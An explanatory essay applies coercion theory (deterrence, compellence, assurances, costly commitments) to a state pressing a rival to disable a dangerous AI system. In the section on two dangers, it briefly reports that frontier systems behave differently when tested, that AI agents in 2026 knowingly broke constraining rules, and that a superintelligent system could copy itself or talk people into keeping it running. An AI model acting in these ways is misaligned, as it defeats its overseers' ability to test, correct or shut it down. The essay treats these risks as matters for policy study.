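# Deterrence and Coercion Between States to Get a Dangerous AI System Disabled

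## What it means to press a rival to disable an AI system

Governments have long tried to keep dangerous weapons out of their rivals' hands, mostly through threats and bargains and occasionally by force. Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem, because one state may see an AI system in a rival country as a danger to itself and want the rival to stop building it or switch it off. The main questions are how it could get the rival to do so, and when both states would shut down such systems together. Research on these questions draws on coercion theory, which took its modern form in the nuclear debates of the 1960s, on the history of arms control, and on a recent literature about AI and national security. Most of that literature is about the United States and China, but the logic applies to any pair of rivals.

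Suppose A and B are nuclear-armed states. A's intelligence services learn that B's leading AI developer has begun a large training run in a data centre whose location A knows, and that the developer already uses an earlier version of the system for its own research. A's government concludes that the system is dangerous, demands that B disable it, and warns of consequences if B refuses. B replies that the system is safe, under control and none of A's business.

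Training and running a large AI model takes compute, which means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. B's system therefore exists as a training run in progress, as stored weights (probably in several places) and as copies running on chips, so shutting down one machine would not disable it.

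### Threats and promises

A is attempting coercion, which means using a threat, perhaps backed by limited force, to change what B chooses to do. In *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military practitioners, Biddle (2020) stresses that coercion works only if the target decides to comply, however strong the coercer is, a feature that soldiers tend to dislike.

If A had threatened B before the training run began, that would have been deterrence, which means persuading a state not to start something by threatening consequences if it does. Now that the run is under way, A needs compellence, which means persuading B to stop or undo what it is already doing. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no good word for this more active kind of threat.

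Either kind of threat must come with a promise, or assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes he won't be shot if he stands still. Here, A must assure B that if B disables the system, A will not punish it anyway or exploit its weakness. B has little reason to comply if it expects sanctions whatever it does, or expects A to race ahead while B's system is disabled. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) argues that even severe and highly credible threats can fail without a believable assurance. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) likewise argues that coercion succeeds only if the target believes the coercer will both punish defiance and show restraint after compliance.

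This literature therefore emphasizes credible commitment, meaning a threat or promise that others believe because the state making it will have reason to keep it or no way to break it. Words alone are rarely enough, since a commitment that a state could cancel by announcement would be worthless. If A threatens to strike B's data centres, B has to judge whether A would really risk war with a nuclear power. If A promises to halt its own AI project in return, B has to judge what would keep A from restarting once B's weights are gone.

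### Before the start and after it

Telling a rival "don't start" puts a state in a quite different position from telling it "shut it down." A state trying to deter can make its threat and wait, indefinitely if the threat works, because the rival has the next move. Compelling a rival usually requires the state to act first, and often to keep up the pressure until the rival gives way. The state therefore needs a form of pressure that it can itself bear for that long.

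Compellence also needs a deadline, or the rival can put off compliance indefinitely. Schelling notes that a rival given too little time can't comply, while one given too much doesn't need to. AI makes the deadline harder to set. If B's system is improving from week to week, a long deadline may expire after the system has become dangerous, while a short one may leave B no time to find out whether A's warning is true.

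The coercing state must also decide how much to demand. A ban on starting a particular training run is fairly easy to state, but an order to stop a running system leaves open whether B must also erase the partly trained weights and get rid of the earlier version that is doing research. Schelling observed that a demand to stop is simple when the activity is discrete, as with spy flights, and murky when the activity is complex and hard to observe, as with support for insurgents. AI development looks closer to the second case. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that favours halting frontier AI development), point out that the infrastructure behind dangerous AI work has many other uses, and that it may be difficult to tell the dangerous work from the rest.

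A's assurance to B is also weaker under compellence, because B has to give something up before it can find out whether A will make a second demand. Under deterrence, A shows its good faith every day that B holds back and A does not carry out its threat.

Deterrence is still not easy with AI. Developers train new models all the time, so "before it starts" has a clear meaning only if both states share an understanding of which training run, or which level of ability, counts as the start.

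### Two different dangers

A ultimately fears superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, or a system well on the way to it. No such system is known to exist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It describes two ways a rival's project could endanger everyone else: the rival might build and control a very capable AI, or it might lose control of it. The paper treats both as grounds for the same threat, but they have very different implications for A's bargaining position.

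Suppose first that B controls its system. A then worries that B will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the state that holds it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how foreign governments might fear that the United States would use such a lead to undermine their countries' survival, and adds that it remains deeply uncertain whether such a lead is technically possible. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it is, arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome (summarized in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A's fear can drive its policy even if it is mistaken. If B shares A's estimate of what the system can do, A is asking B to give up the most valuable thing it has, so A would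 need to make a very heavy threat or offer a matching sacrifice of its own.

Now suppose B has lost control of the system, so it acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Threatening the AI is probably useless. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) explains that deterrence assumes an adversary that perceives threats and changes course to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to have those incentives. A can still address B's government, whose interest here is close to A's because the system endangers B at least as much as A.

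B may refuse because it does not believe its system is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligent AI to dismiss it as science fiction. Pride would be another obstacle, because B would have to admit, at a rival's insistence, that its flagship project had escaped its makers' control. B may also fear what A will do while B's systems are off, and that fear can remain even after B accepts the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

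A larger threat may help A in the first situation and hurt it in the second. A rival that wanted B to switch off a perfectly obedient system would have strong reason to claim that the system was out of control, so B will discount the warning. The harder A pushes, the more the warning looks like a trick. B would respond to evidence that its own engineers can check, together with some protection against exploitation while the system is down.

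A may not know which situation it is in, and B may not either. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether developers would notice a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its makers meant to give it) before it gained the upper hand. Frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour, and incidents in 2026 gave evidence of AI agents knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain them. Rendall and colleagues also call it a fallacy that humans can shut a system down if things go wrong, because a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself or talk people into leaving it on. Nobody has observed such a system, but if they are right, a demand to disable a runaway system is worth making only before it becomes superintelligent.

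### What "disable" can mean

"Disable it" can refer to several acts, which differ most in how easily B could reverse them. The list below runs roughly from most to least reversible.

1. B pauses the training run. Developers save the weights at intervals, so engineers can pick up from the last saved copy. B loses time and not much else.
2. B withdraws the model from use. The weights stay in storage and B can put the model back to work quickly, though anyone who had come to depend on it has to manage without it in the meantime.
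3. B seals or deletes the weights. Sealing puts the file under a lock that B cannot open alone, or cannot open unnoticed. Deletion forces B to train the model again, probably faster the second time, since its engineers still know how they did it.
4. B shuts the data centre. Everything that ran there stops, harmless work included. If B only cuts the power, it can restore it. If it strips out the equipment, restarting is a building project.
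5. B, or an attacker, destroys the chips. B then has to find replacements from a concentrated supply chain. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

The order is not strict, since deleting every copy of a model that took months to train may set B back further than a week without power. Duration also matters. Barnett and Scher distinguish a short pause of months to years from a moratorium that might last decades, and they want states to build the means for both, at several levels of severity, before anyone needs them.

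Each step also leaves part of the capability in place. Destroying chips does not remove a copy of the weights stored in another building, and deleting the weights leaves B with the chips to train a successor. A demand that names only the chips or only the weights therefore leaves open a route to breakout, a secret or sudden advance past the agreed limit. If an uncontrolled system has already copied itself to computers outside B's reach, no step on the list is enough by itself.

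A will tend to want the demands at the bottom of the list, and B those at the top. In an acute crisis there is a case for B's preference, because A has to demand something B can do before the deadline. B could pause a run within a day, but proving that no copy of the weights survives would take far longer, if B could prove it at all.

### Who does the disabling

A could try to disable the system directly, by sabotage or by a strike on the data centre. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes this kind of brute force, which is taking what you want, from coercion, which is making someone give it to you. Brute force is attractive because it needs no decision from B, but it achieves only what A can do without B's help. A might wreck a building full of chips, but it can't order B's engineers to list every place where they stored the weights, as B's government can. An attack can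 also serve as coercion if A damages one site and threatens the rest, but then the outcome again depends on what B decides.

B may instead disable the system alone, under pressure from A. This spares both sides an attack and allows thorough measures, such as sealing the weights under inspection, but it leaves B vulnerable if A continues its own project.

Finally, both states could disable their systems together. Each would give up something comparable, so neither would have to trust the other with a lead, but each would have to check on the other. A joint off-switch would provide a technical means of doing this by letting either state, or both together, halt specified hardware or systems. For Barnett and Scher, the choice between pausing alone and pausing together depends on the size of the United States' lead over China. If the lead is large, the United States could pause alone for a while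 and use the time to negotiate, but if it is small or nonexistent, the pause would have to include China from the start.

### How close the leading states are

Analysts dispute the size of that gap, partly because they measure it in different units. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. That is close to an earlier official finding from April, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American systems, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia (2026).

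In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a more dramatic narrowing of the gap. The top Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind on benchmark scores, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Business Times, 2026). The comparison uses a single test, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese. This finding and the estimates in months can both be true, since a couple of points on one test may represent months of work. The estimates in months are more useful for the case of A and B, because a state that pauses loses time.

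Even if A and B are close in ability, they may not be pursuing the same goal, and A could easily misjudge what B's project is for. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, at least judging by its public statements and conduct. They also note that Washington has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, which is odd behaviour for a government in an all-out race.

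Still, a gap of this size affects how much a state would lose by complying with a demand. If the follower is eight months behind and both sides otherwise advance at the same speed, a six-month stop by the follower alone would leave it fourteen months behind, while a six-month stop by the leader alone would cut its lead to two months. Neither is likely to accept stopping alone without knowing what the other will do with the time, and the leader may not know how much of its lead it can safely give up. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, describes talking to people in Washington who wanted the United States to be further ahead before it slowed down. When asked how far ahead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

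## How threats change a rival's decision

If A wants B to disable its system, A has to make disabling it look better to B than carrying on. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) explains how a threat can do this and why it often can't. Schelling defines a threat narrowly, as a declaration by A that if B misbehaves, A will do something it would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. If B ignored a threat to its data centres, A might well prefer to do nothing, and B can work that out in advance.

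A therefore has to change its own incentives before B decides, and let B see the change. A could stake so much of its reputation on the threat that backing down would hurt it more than following through. It could also give the final decision to someone who would want to carry out the threat.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt A more than B. If B is sure that A will act, B only has to consider whether complying or refusing would be worse for B. Schelling points out that truck drivers stop for pedestrians who step in front of them, even though the pedestrians would be hurt far more in a collision.

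Convincing B is harder when the threat relies on a secret. To prove that it can overcome B's defences, A may have to reveal something that helps B repair them. Schelling described this dilemma for weapons in general. It seems especially sharp for cyber sabotage, because B may be able to fix a vulnerability once it knows about it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that secrecy makes it unusually hard for states to demonstrate their military AI.

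### Threats that leave something to chance

B probably won't believe that A would deliberately start a nuclear war over a training run. Schelling proposed threatening only a risk of disaster. If one of two people in a boat says "row, or I'll drown us both," the other won't believe him, but will have reason to row if he starts rocking the boat, because neither fully controls whether it capsizes.

The risk has to be partly outside A's control. If A says only that it "may" strike and will decide later, B learns that A has not committed itself. A also can't raise the risk just by announcing an increase. Schelling remarks that a government can't tell its enemy that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. A has to do something that makes the situation harder to control, such as putting forces on alert.

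Schelling also calculated how large the risk should be. Let B's outcome be worth 0 if it complies, 1 if it defies A and nothing happens, and −X if it defies A and disaster follows. If defiance brings disaster with probability π, B does better by complying when

π > 1/(1 + X).

If disaster is nine times as bad for B as successful defiance is good, any risk above 10 per cent is enough.

A has a reason to stay near that minimum, because the threat may fail whatever its size. A may have misread B, or B may not have received the message. If the probability of such a failure is P, and A gains 1 when B complies and loses Y in a disaster, the threat is worth 1 − P − PπY to A. With illustrative values of P = 0.1 and Y = 30, threatening certain disaster (π = 1) is worth −2.1, which is worse than making no threat, while threatening a 15 per cent risk (π = 0.15) is worth 0.45.

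With compellence, the pressure often has to start before B complies, so A bears some of the risk even if the threat works. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that could start a war on any day and would keep spinning until the enemy gave way. A 1 per cent risk of disaster each week adds up to almost 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year. A might accept that risk for a quick pause in training, but is unlikely to accept it for as long as it takes to prove that every copy of the weights is gone.

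### Why it is harder to make a state stop

Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence, partly because the coercer generally has to move first and needs to set a deadline. In the Cuban missile crisis, Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, set no deadline and told the Soviets he would wait for their answer until hell froze over. In the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev calls this bad strategy because the Soviets could have stalled until their missiles were operational.

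The pressure must also fit the timetable of the demand. Schelling argues that if A switches from slow pressure, such as sanctions, to an intense crisis, it has to change its demands to match.

Compliance is also more humiliating under compellence than under deterrence. A state deterred from acting can say it never meant to act, but the Soviet Union could not pretend that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Pressure can make B keener to comply while making compliance more humiliating, and Schelling warned that some compellent threats defeat themselves in this way. He suggested that private or somewhat vague demands might be less embarrassing to meet. A demand about AI can't be very vague, since B has to know whether "stop" covers the stored weights, but keeping the demand private could help a good deal. Developers pause training runs for many technical reasons, so B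 could present a pause as its own idea, which it could hardly do after stripping out a data centre.

B's government also has factions, and its most powerful officials may be the ones most committed to the project. Schelling notes that coercion sometimes works only after influence inside the target government has shifted to other people. Lonergan points out that the private companies building an AI system may have different interests from their government, and that they may be the ones a threat has to persuade.

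Lonergan's essay also gives reasons to doubt that deterrence would be much easier than compellence for AI. A state can't clearly forbid a future system whose characteristics it can't describe, and it may have no reliable sign that a rival is about to cross the line. If everyone expects the system to bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be large enough to deter a rival. Lonergan thinks states have a better chance of deterring particular uses of AI than its development. She acknowledges that nobody has tested these ideas yet, but they suggest that the difference in difficulty between deterrence and compellence is smaller for AI than it was for missiles in Cuba.

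### Punishment, denial and sabotage

A threat can work by punishment, which makes defiance more harmful to the rival, or by denial, which makes it less rewarding. Threatening sanctions on B's whole economy is punishment, because B could suffer them and still have a working AI system. Convincing B that the system will never work is denial. The political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote about both in a 1959 monograph that Schelling cites.

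Sabotage of an AI project is mainly denial. If A ruins a training run, B loses what it was trying to get. If the attack cuts power to a nearby city, it also punishes B. But an attack that achieves its aim without any decision by B is still brute force, not coercion. According to Biddle, a draft of an American military publication confused the two, using "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force. A planner who made that mistake could destroy a data centre and assume that B had given up.

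A threat of denial is easier to believe than a threat of punishment because A wants B's project to fail anyway and, apart from the risk of retaliation, would not be reluctant to act. But the same motive makes A's assurance harder to believe. If A would like the project to fail whether or not B complies, B has reason to doubt that A would leave a paused system alone.

### A worked example

Schelling used a small game to show that a threat can fail if it doesn't come with a promise to spare a target that complies. The target gets 5 if it refuses and goes unpunished, 1 if it refuses and is punished, and 0 if it complies but is harmed anyway. With only the threat, the target expects harm either way, so it has no reason to comply. If the other player also promises to hold back, complying is worth 4, which is more than the 1 for refusing, and the threat works.

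In practice B will be unsure about both the threat and the promise. Schelling mentions a watchdog that might bite people who don't trespass, and he treats that risk as a drawback for the dog's owner. The risk also gives passers-by less reason to stay off the property, since the dog may bite them on the pavement anyway.

The following example, whose numbers are purely an illustration, includes this problem from B's side:

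- B gains G by keeping the system.
- If B defies A, it suffers harm D with probability p.
- If B complies, it suffers the same harm anyway with probability q.
- If B keeps the system, the system escapes control with probability r, at a cost to B of H.

On average, defiance leaves B with G − pD − rH, and compliance leaves it with −qD. B does better by complying when

(p − q)D + rH > G.

Let G = 40, D = 100, H = 200, r = 0.05, p = 0.6 and q = 0.4. The left side is 30, which is less than 40, so B defies A. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

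| Change | (p − q)D | rH | Total, against G = 40 | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 30 | Defies |
| Better assurance: q falls to 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 50 | Complies |
| Better evidence of danger: r rises to 0.2 | 20 | 40 | 60 | Complies |
| Bigger threat: D rises to 160 | 32 | 10 | 42 | Complies |

Better assurance or better evidence of danger can therefore influence B as much as a bigger threat would, and may also be safer. To threaten more harm, A might build up forces that make B more afraid of an attack after it complies. If D rises to 160 but q also rises to 0.5, the total falls to 26, and A is worse off than before.

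Strong enough evidence of danger can also give B a reason to disable the system without any threat from A. When r is 0.2, B's expected loss from an escape is 40, which equals its gain from the system, so B is indifferent between keeping the system and disabling it. When r is higher, B prefers to disable it.

The example leaves out humiliation, which belongs with G on the right side. In the row with better assurance, B complies only if the humiliation of giving in to A is less than 10.

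Suppose B also expects denial, in the form of sabotage that has probability s of stopping the system before it benefits B or escapes. In the starting case the system is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so the risk of sabotage lowers its expected value to (1 − s) × 30. Complying spares B an expected 20 in punishment, so B complies once s passes one third. If complying did not reduce the expected punishment (p = q), B would continue unless sabotage was certain to succeed, because the example leaves out the project's cost. Real AI projects are expensive, so denial alone could work if the system's expected value to B fell below the project's cost.

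### Threats and warnings

A can also warn B about the consequences of B's conduct. Schelling used "warning" for a statement about what the speaker would have good reason to do anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway, but if he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. A warning needs no special commitment, but the speaker still has to convince the listener that it is true.

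The engineer Eric Drexler builds on this distinction in *Coercive Cooperation*. To illustrate it, he says that everyone believes a state that says it will defend its homeland, but a threat to answer an attack on an ally with a nuclear strike is harder to believe because the strike could ruin the state that launches it. Drexler proposes that a state should press its rival to leave the AI arms race mainly by warning it of the risks the race creates for both. He expects warnings to be more credible and less provocative than threats.

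Drexler bases his proposal on payoffs in which cooperation is worth 95 to each side, while domination is worth 100 to the winner and −100 to the loser. Winning the race is therefore barely better than cooperating, and he thinks states race mostly because they don't believe cooperation is feasible. He proposes redirecting the competition towards defensive systems that each side can verify, which is a different aim from getting one AI system disabled. His proposal also relies on the large assumption that advanced AI will make such a defence possible.

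Drexler also stretches Schelling's term "warning" to cover dangers that nobody would inflict on purpose. Schelling uses it for statements about what the speaker will do. A could give B both kinds of warning. "If you are about to gain a decisive advantage, we will have little to lose by attacking" is a warning in Schelling's sense, and it raises p if B believes it. "Your system endangers you too" is closer to Drexler's usage and is meant to raise r.

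B has reason to discount the second statement, since A would probably make it whether or not it was true. Suppose, for illustration, that B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its system will escape, and expects A to raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if the system will escape and 80 per cent of the time if it won't. A's warning should then raise B's estimate only to about 5.6 per cent. Now suppose B's own engineers run a test that detects 80 per cent of systems that would escape and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those that wouldn't. If the test flags the system, B should raise its estimate to about 30 per cent, far above the level at which it would comply in the example above.

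A can still make its warning useful by showing B where to look, for example by handing over a test that B can repeat or describing a failure in one of A's own systems. A would be more convincing still if it had shut down a similar system at home, since a government that only wanted to hobble its rival would be reluctant to do that. B would find it hard to take the warning seriously if A kept its own version running. B's own specialists might also be more receptive than its leaders. Drexler expects some analysts and officials on the other side to favour the safer course already, and B's leaders may listen to them when they would not listen to A.

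Drexler adds that if B rejects mutual security while understanding that it is feasible, the refusal signals possible hostile intent, and A would naturally respond with military preparations. But A can't easily tell whether B has understood, because a government that thinks the warning is a trick would also refuse. If A mistakes disbelief for hostility and arms itself, B will take that as proof that its suspicion was right.

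### Acquiescence and prior agreement

Instead of coercing B, A could acquiesce and let it go ahead. Most smaller states will have no other choice, and great powers have sometimes done the same. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the atomic bomb, or later the hydrogen bomb. Acquiescence avoids a confrontation, but it lets B decide on its own how carefully to test the system and what to do with it. Acquiescing could still be A's best option if A thinks a crisis would be more dangerous than the system.

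The two states could also agree, before B deploys the system, that neither will use such a system until it has passed safety tests that both accept, and that certain uses are off limits. The safety tests would probably be easier to negotiate, since neither government wants a system that nobody controls. Limits on use would be more contentious because peaceful research can also produce weapons.

An agreement changes more of B's calculation than a threat does, because limits that also bind A reduce both what B gives up and B's fear of what A will do afterwards. Schelling saw a reason for a state to renounce a weapon even without an agreement. If its enemies know that it is close to an irresistible surprise-attack weapon, it may want to renounce the weapon before one of them attacks in desperation, though it would first have to find a way to make the renunciation believable.

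Negotiation takes time, however, and B may have no interest in it until A applies some pressure. Pressure alone may not have a lasting effect, because sanctions and covert operations can delay a determined state without making it give up, and each new round risks escalation that neither side wants. A's most plausible use of a threat may be to bring B to an agreement that it would otherwise put off until too late.

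### The values of p, q and r

A can't tell from theory whether B will comply. *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, in Military Strategy Magazine, criticizes Schelling's concepts of bargaining and coercion as a "positive doctrine," the sort of manual for action that Clausewitz distrusted. The inequality would make a poor manual because it shows only which beliefs matter. A would still have to find out what B believes.

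A may find it hard to judge even B's basic preferences. In Schelling's example, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy court as a hostage may be unable to convince the enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her. A has a similar problem judging how much B values its AI system and how much B would mind losing control of it.

The three probabilities depend on different facts. B's estimate of p depends on whether A can and will carry out its threat, and past threats are at best a rough guide to that. Its estimate of q depends on A's motives after B complies and on what would restrain A. Estimating r is a technical problem. Specialists disagree about the answer, and B's leaders may trust none of them.

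In the example, small differences in p, q or r decide whether B complies. With everything else at its starting value, B complies if p is above 0.7, if q is below 0.3 or if r is above 0.1. Each threshold is within ten percentage points of a value at which B defies A, and two well-informed analysts could easily disagree by more than that.

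## Assurances and credible commitments

B can fully believe A's threat and still refuse if it fears that complying will invite further demands or leave it defenceless. Both fears raise q in the inequality above.

This may help explain why powerful states are poor at coercion even though their threats are easy to believe. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) puts their success rate at about a third.

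### Why weak states defy strong ones

Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) presents a bargaining model in which giving in damages the target's reputation, because a state that yields once may look easy to coerce. A challenger that understood this could compensate the target with a side payment or demand less. Sechser argues that militarily strong challengers tend to underestimate the damage and so offer too little. He illustrates the argument with the crisis of 1939, when Finland refused Soviet demands for territory and fought a far stronger neighbour.

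A model and one case can show that such a refusal makes sense, but not how common the motive is. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, therefore examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that states gave in more readily when they did not expect further challenges. However, such records provide little evidence of what the targets were thinking.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tried to measure those beliefs directly with the survey experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus, and threatens to put pressure on American forces in the East China Sea if it refuses. They randomly varied whether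 China or the United States was militarily superior in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more.

On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more believable and the assurance about 0.2 points less believable. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam made the assurance about a third of a point more believable and did not weaken the threat. It also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

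Greater power still helped China on balance, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and his co-authors note that the typical respondent was undecided about the threat, so greater power could make it more convincing. If respondents had already taken the threat for granted, more power might have backfired. The respondents were ordinary citizens, and the islands were not theirs. A government deciding whether to give up a system that its defence might depend on would probably worry more about further demands.

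The two explanations lead to different advice for A. If B refuses in order to protect its reputation, as Sechser suggests, A could compensate B or help it hide the concession. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro think targets more often refuse because they expect intolerable demands to follow whether or not they comply. In that case, a side payment won't help much, since B would expect to lose it later.

### The assurance dilemma

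Pauly argues that A faces an assurance dilemma, because the steps that make its threats severe and believable also make its promise to hold back less believable. His main evidence is case studies of the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, based on archives and, for Iraq, recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. He finds that doubts about assurances delayed agreement more often than doubts about threats. The records show what some leaders feared, but four cases from one field can't establish how often this happens elsewhere.

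*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, applies the idea to Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off oil exports that made up about 80 per cent of Japan's supply. When Japan offered concessions in August, Roosevelt responded with two more conditions, and in November he added ten demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would stay whatever they did, and attacked a country they knew to be much stronger. Pauly accepts that coercion theory can't fully explain a war begun by a fanatical and militaristic government.

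Some coercers intend to attack whatever the target does. Pauly describes how even a coercer that sincerely intends to spare a compliant target can weaken its own assurance by attaching several demands to the same punishment. If state A withholds chips from state B because of both the dangerous system and a border dispute, B can't expect to get the chips by disabling the system alone.

A's leader may also promise to stop punishing B but be unable to keep an ally, a legislature or an intelligence agency from continuing. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and then tried to call off the raid while the city negotiated. His order reached the air base late, and the bombers arrived just as Rotterdam surrendered.

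Compliance can also give A new information that makes it want more. Suppose B opens its data centres to prove that it has disabled one system, and A's inspectors find a second. B then faces another demand because it let the inspectors in.

Pauly's remedies follow from these causes. A can attach a separate penalty to each demand and lift each penalty separately. It can also win over or shut out anyone who might undermine the bargain. Finally, A can tell B what A already knows, so that B has less to fear from admitting it. With AI, this last remedy could hurt A, since A might have to reveal how it found B's data centres.

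Sanctions already in force create an extra difficulty because A has to act to lift them, perhaps against opposition at home, whereas it can keep a promise not to attack by simply not attacking. According to Pauly, the most reassuring threat is one that loses its force when the target complies. A threat to sabotage B's training run comes close to this if B deletes everything, because there is no longer a run to sabotage. If B only pauses the run, A can still sabotage it.

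### When power is about to shift

A good reputation can persuade B that A means well now, but it does less to solve a problem that the political scientist Robert Powell analysed in 2006. Two states that know each other's aims and strength perfectly may still fail to reach a deal when a large shift in power is coming. The state about to gain power would like to secure peace by promising the other a share later, but the other can foresee that the rising state will have no reason to keep that promise once it has the power.

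Suppose two states, A and B, have to divide something worth 100 in each of three years. While both have AI systems, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a confrontation, which would cost each side 20 and give the winner the full 300. Each can therefore expect 0.5 × 300 − 20 = 130 from a confrontation now, so both would prefer an even split, which gives them 150 each.

Now suppose A wants B to disable its system while A keeps its own, and that disabling it would cut B's chance of winning to 10 per cent from the second year. A confrontation would then be worth 0.1 × 200 − 20 = 0 to B, so A could keep everything for itself. Even if A gave B the entire 100 in the first year, B would still be 30 short of what it expects from a confrontation now. A would willingly promise the other 30 for later, but nothing would force it to keep that promise.

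A smaller shift would make a deal possible. If B's chance fell only to 25 per cent, a later confrontation would be worth 30 to B. A would then have to leave B at least 30, and could give it the other 100 immediately. The harder the shutdown is to reverse, the further B's chance falls, so the measures that would reassure A most are also those that would weaken B most if B took them alone.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro treat Powell's problem as an especially stark case of a weak assurance. They think a reputation for restraint might ease it, but only if the coercer values that reputation more than what it would gain by breaking its word.

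### Making a promise costly to break

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They want to keep a frightened rival from starting a war. A has a different goal, which is to get B to disable its system, but A has to make much the same promise.

Credible assurances face two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that consequences which restrain a state today may matter little to it once AI has made it far stronger and richer. The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change, because new leaders take office or because power tempts the existing ones. Another state may trust the current president and still fear the successor.

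The table sets out their four kinds of costly signal, together with what they call foreclosure guarantees.

| Commitment | When A bears the cost | AI example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A publicly vows to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A pays for research on making AI systems follow written limits | An aggressive state would pay too |
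| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | A keeps funding that research every year | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A places AI chips in a country it does not control | The chips may be worth little compared with dominance |
| Foreclosure guarantee | It gives up the option of dominating B | A builds only AI systems that refuse to help attack other states | Developers can't yet make refusals reliable |

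Sunk costs are a weak way for a state to show that it is restrained. In Patell and Guest's model, A is either restrained, and gains nothing by dominating B, or aggressive. Suppose an aggressive A would gain 50 by dominating B, and either type would lose 10 in a preventive conflict now. An aggressive A would accept a sunk cost of up to 60 to keep B from fighting now, since it would avoid the conflict and dominate B later. A restrained A would accept no more than 10. Any sunk cost large enough to deter an aggressive A from posing as restrained would therefore be far too large for a restrained A. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

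If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 50, even an aggressive A does no better by dominating B, so B does not need to know whether A is aggressive. A penalty that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the voters seemed to benefit. Other governments would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them.

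A's promise may not reassure B even if A's present leaders are sincere, because a later government could be aggressive (the type-shift problem). Let C be the harm to B from a conflict now and L the harm to B if A later dominates it. If nothing would bind an aggressive government, B holds back only if the probability of getting one is at most C/L. If domination would be 20 times as bad for B as a conflict now, B fights when that probability is above 5 per cent.

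### Model rules, institutions and deposits

Patell and Guest propose combining several measures, since none is likely to be enough alone. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. They see this mainly as a signal for now, because users still find ways around such limits and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove them.

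Institutions could make the limits harder to drop. The government could restrict who may use versions without them, publish its procedure for changing them, and appoint people with a record of restraint to senior posts. Congress could insist that the president consult it before a first strike. A 2014 bill on consultation defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. A surprise attack using AI might fall outside that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Patell and Guest also warn that tighter rules for secret weapons programmes might alarm rivals by suggesting that a new AI weapon was on the way.

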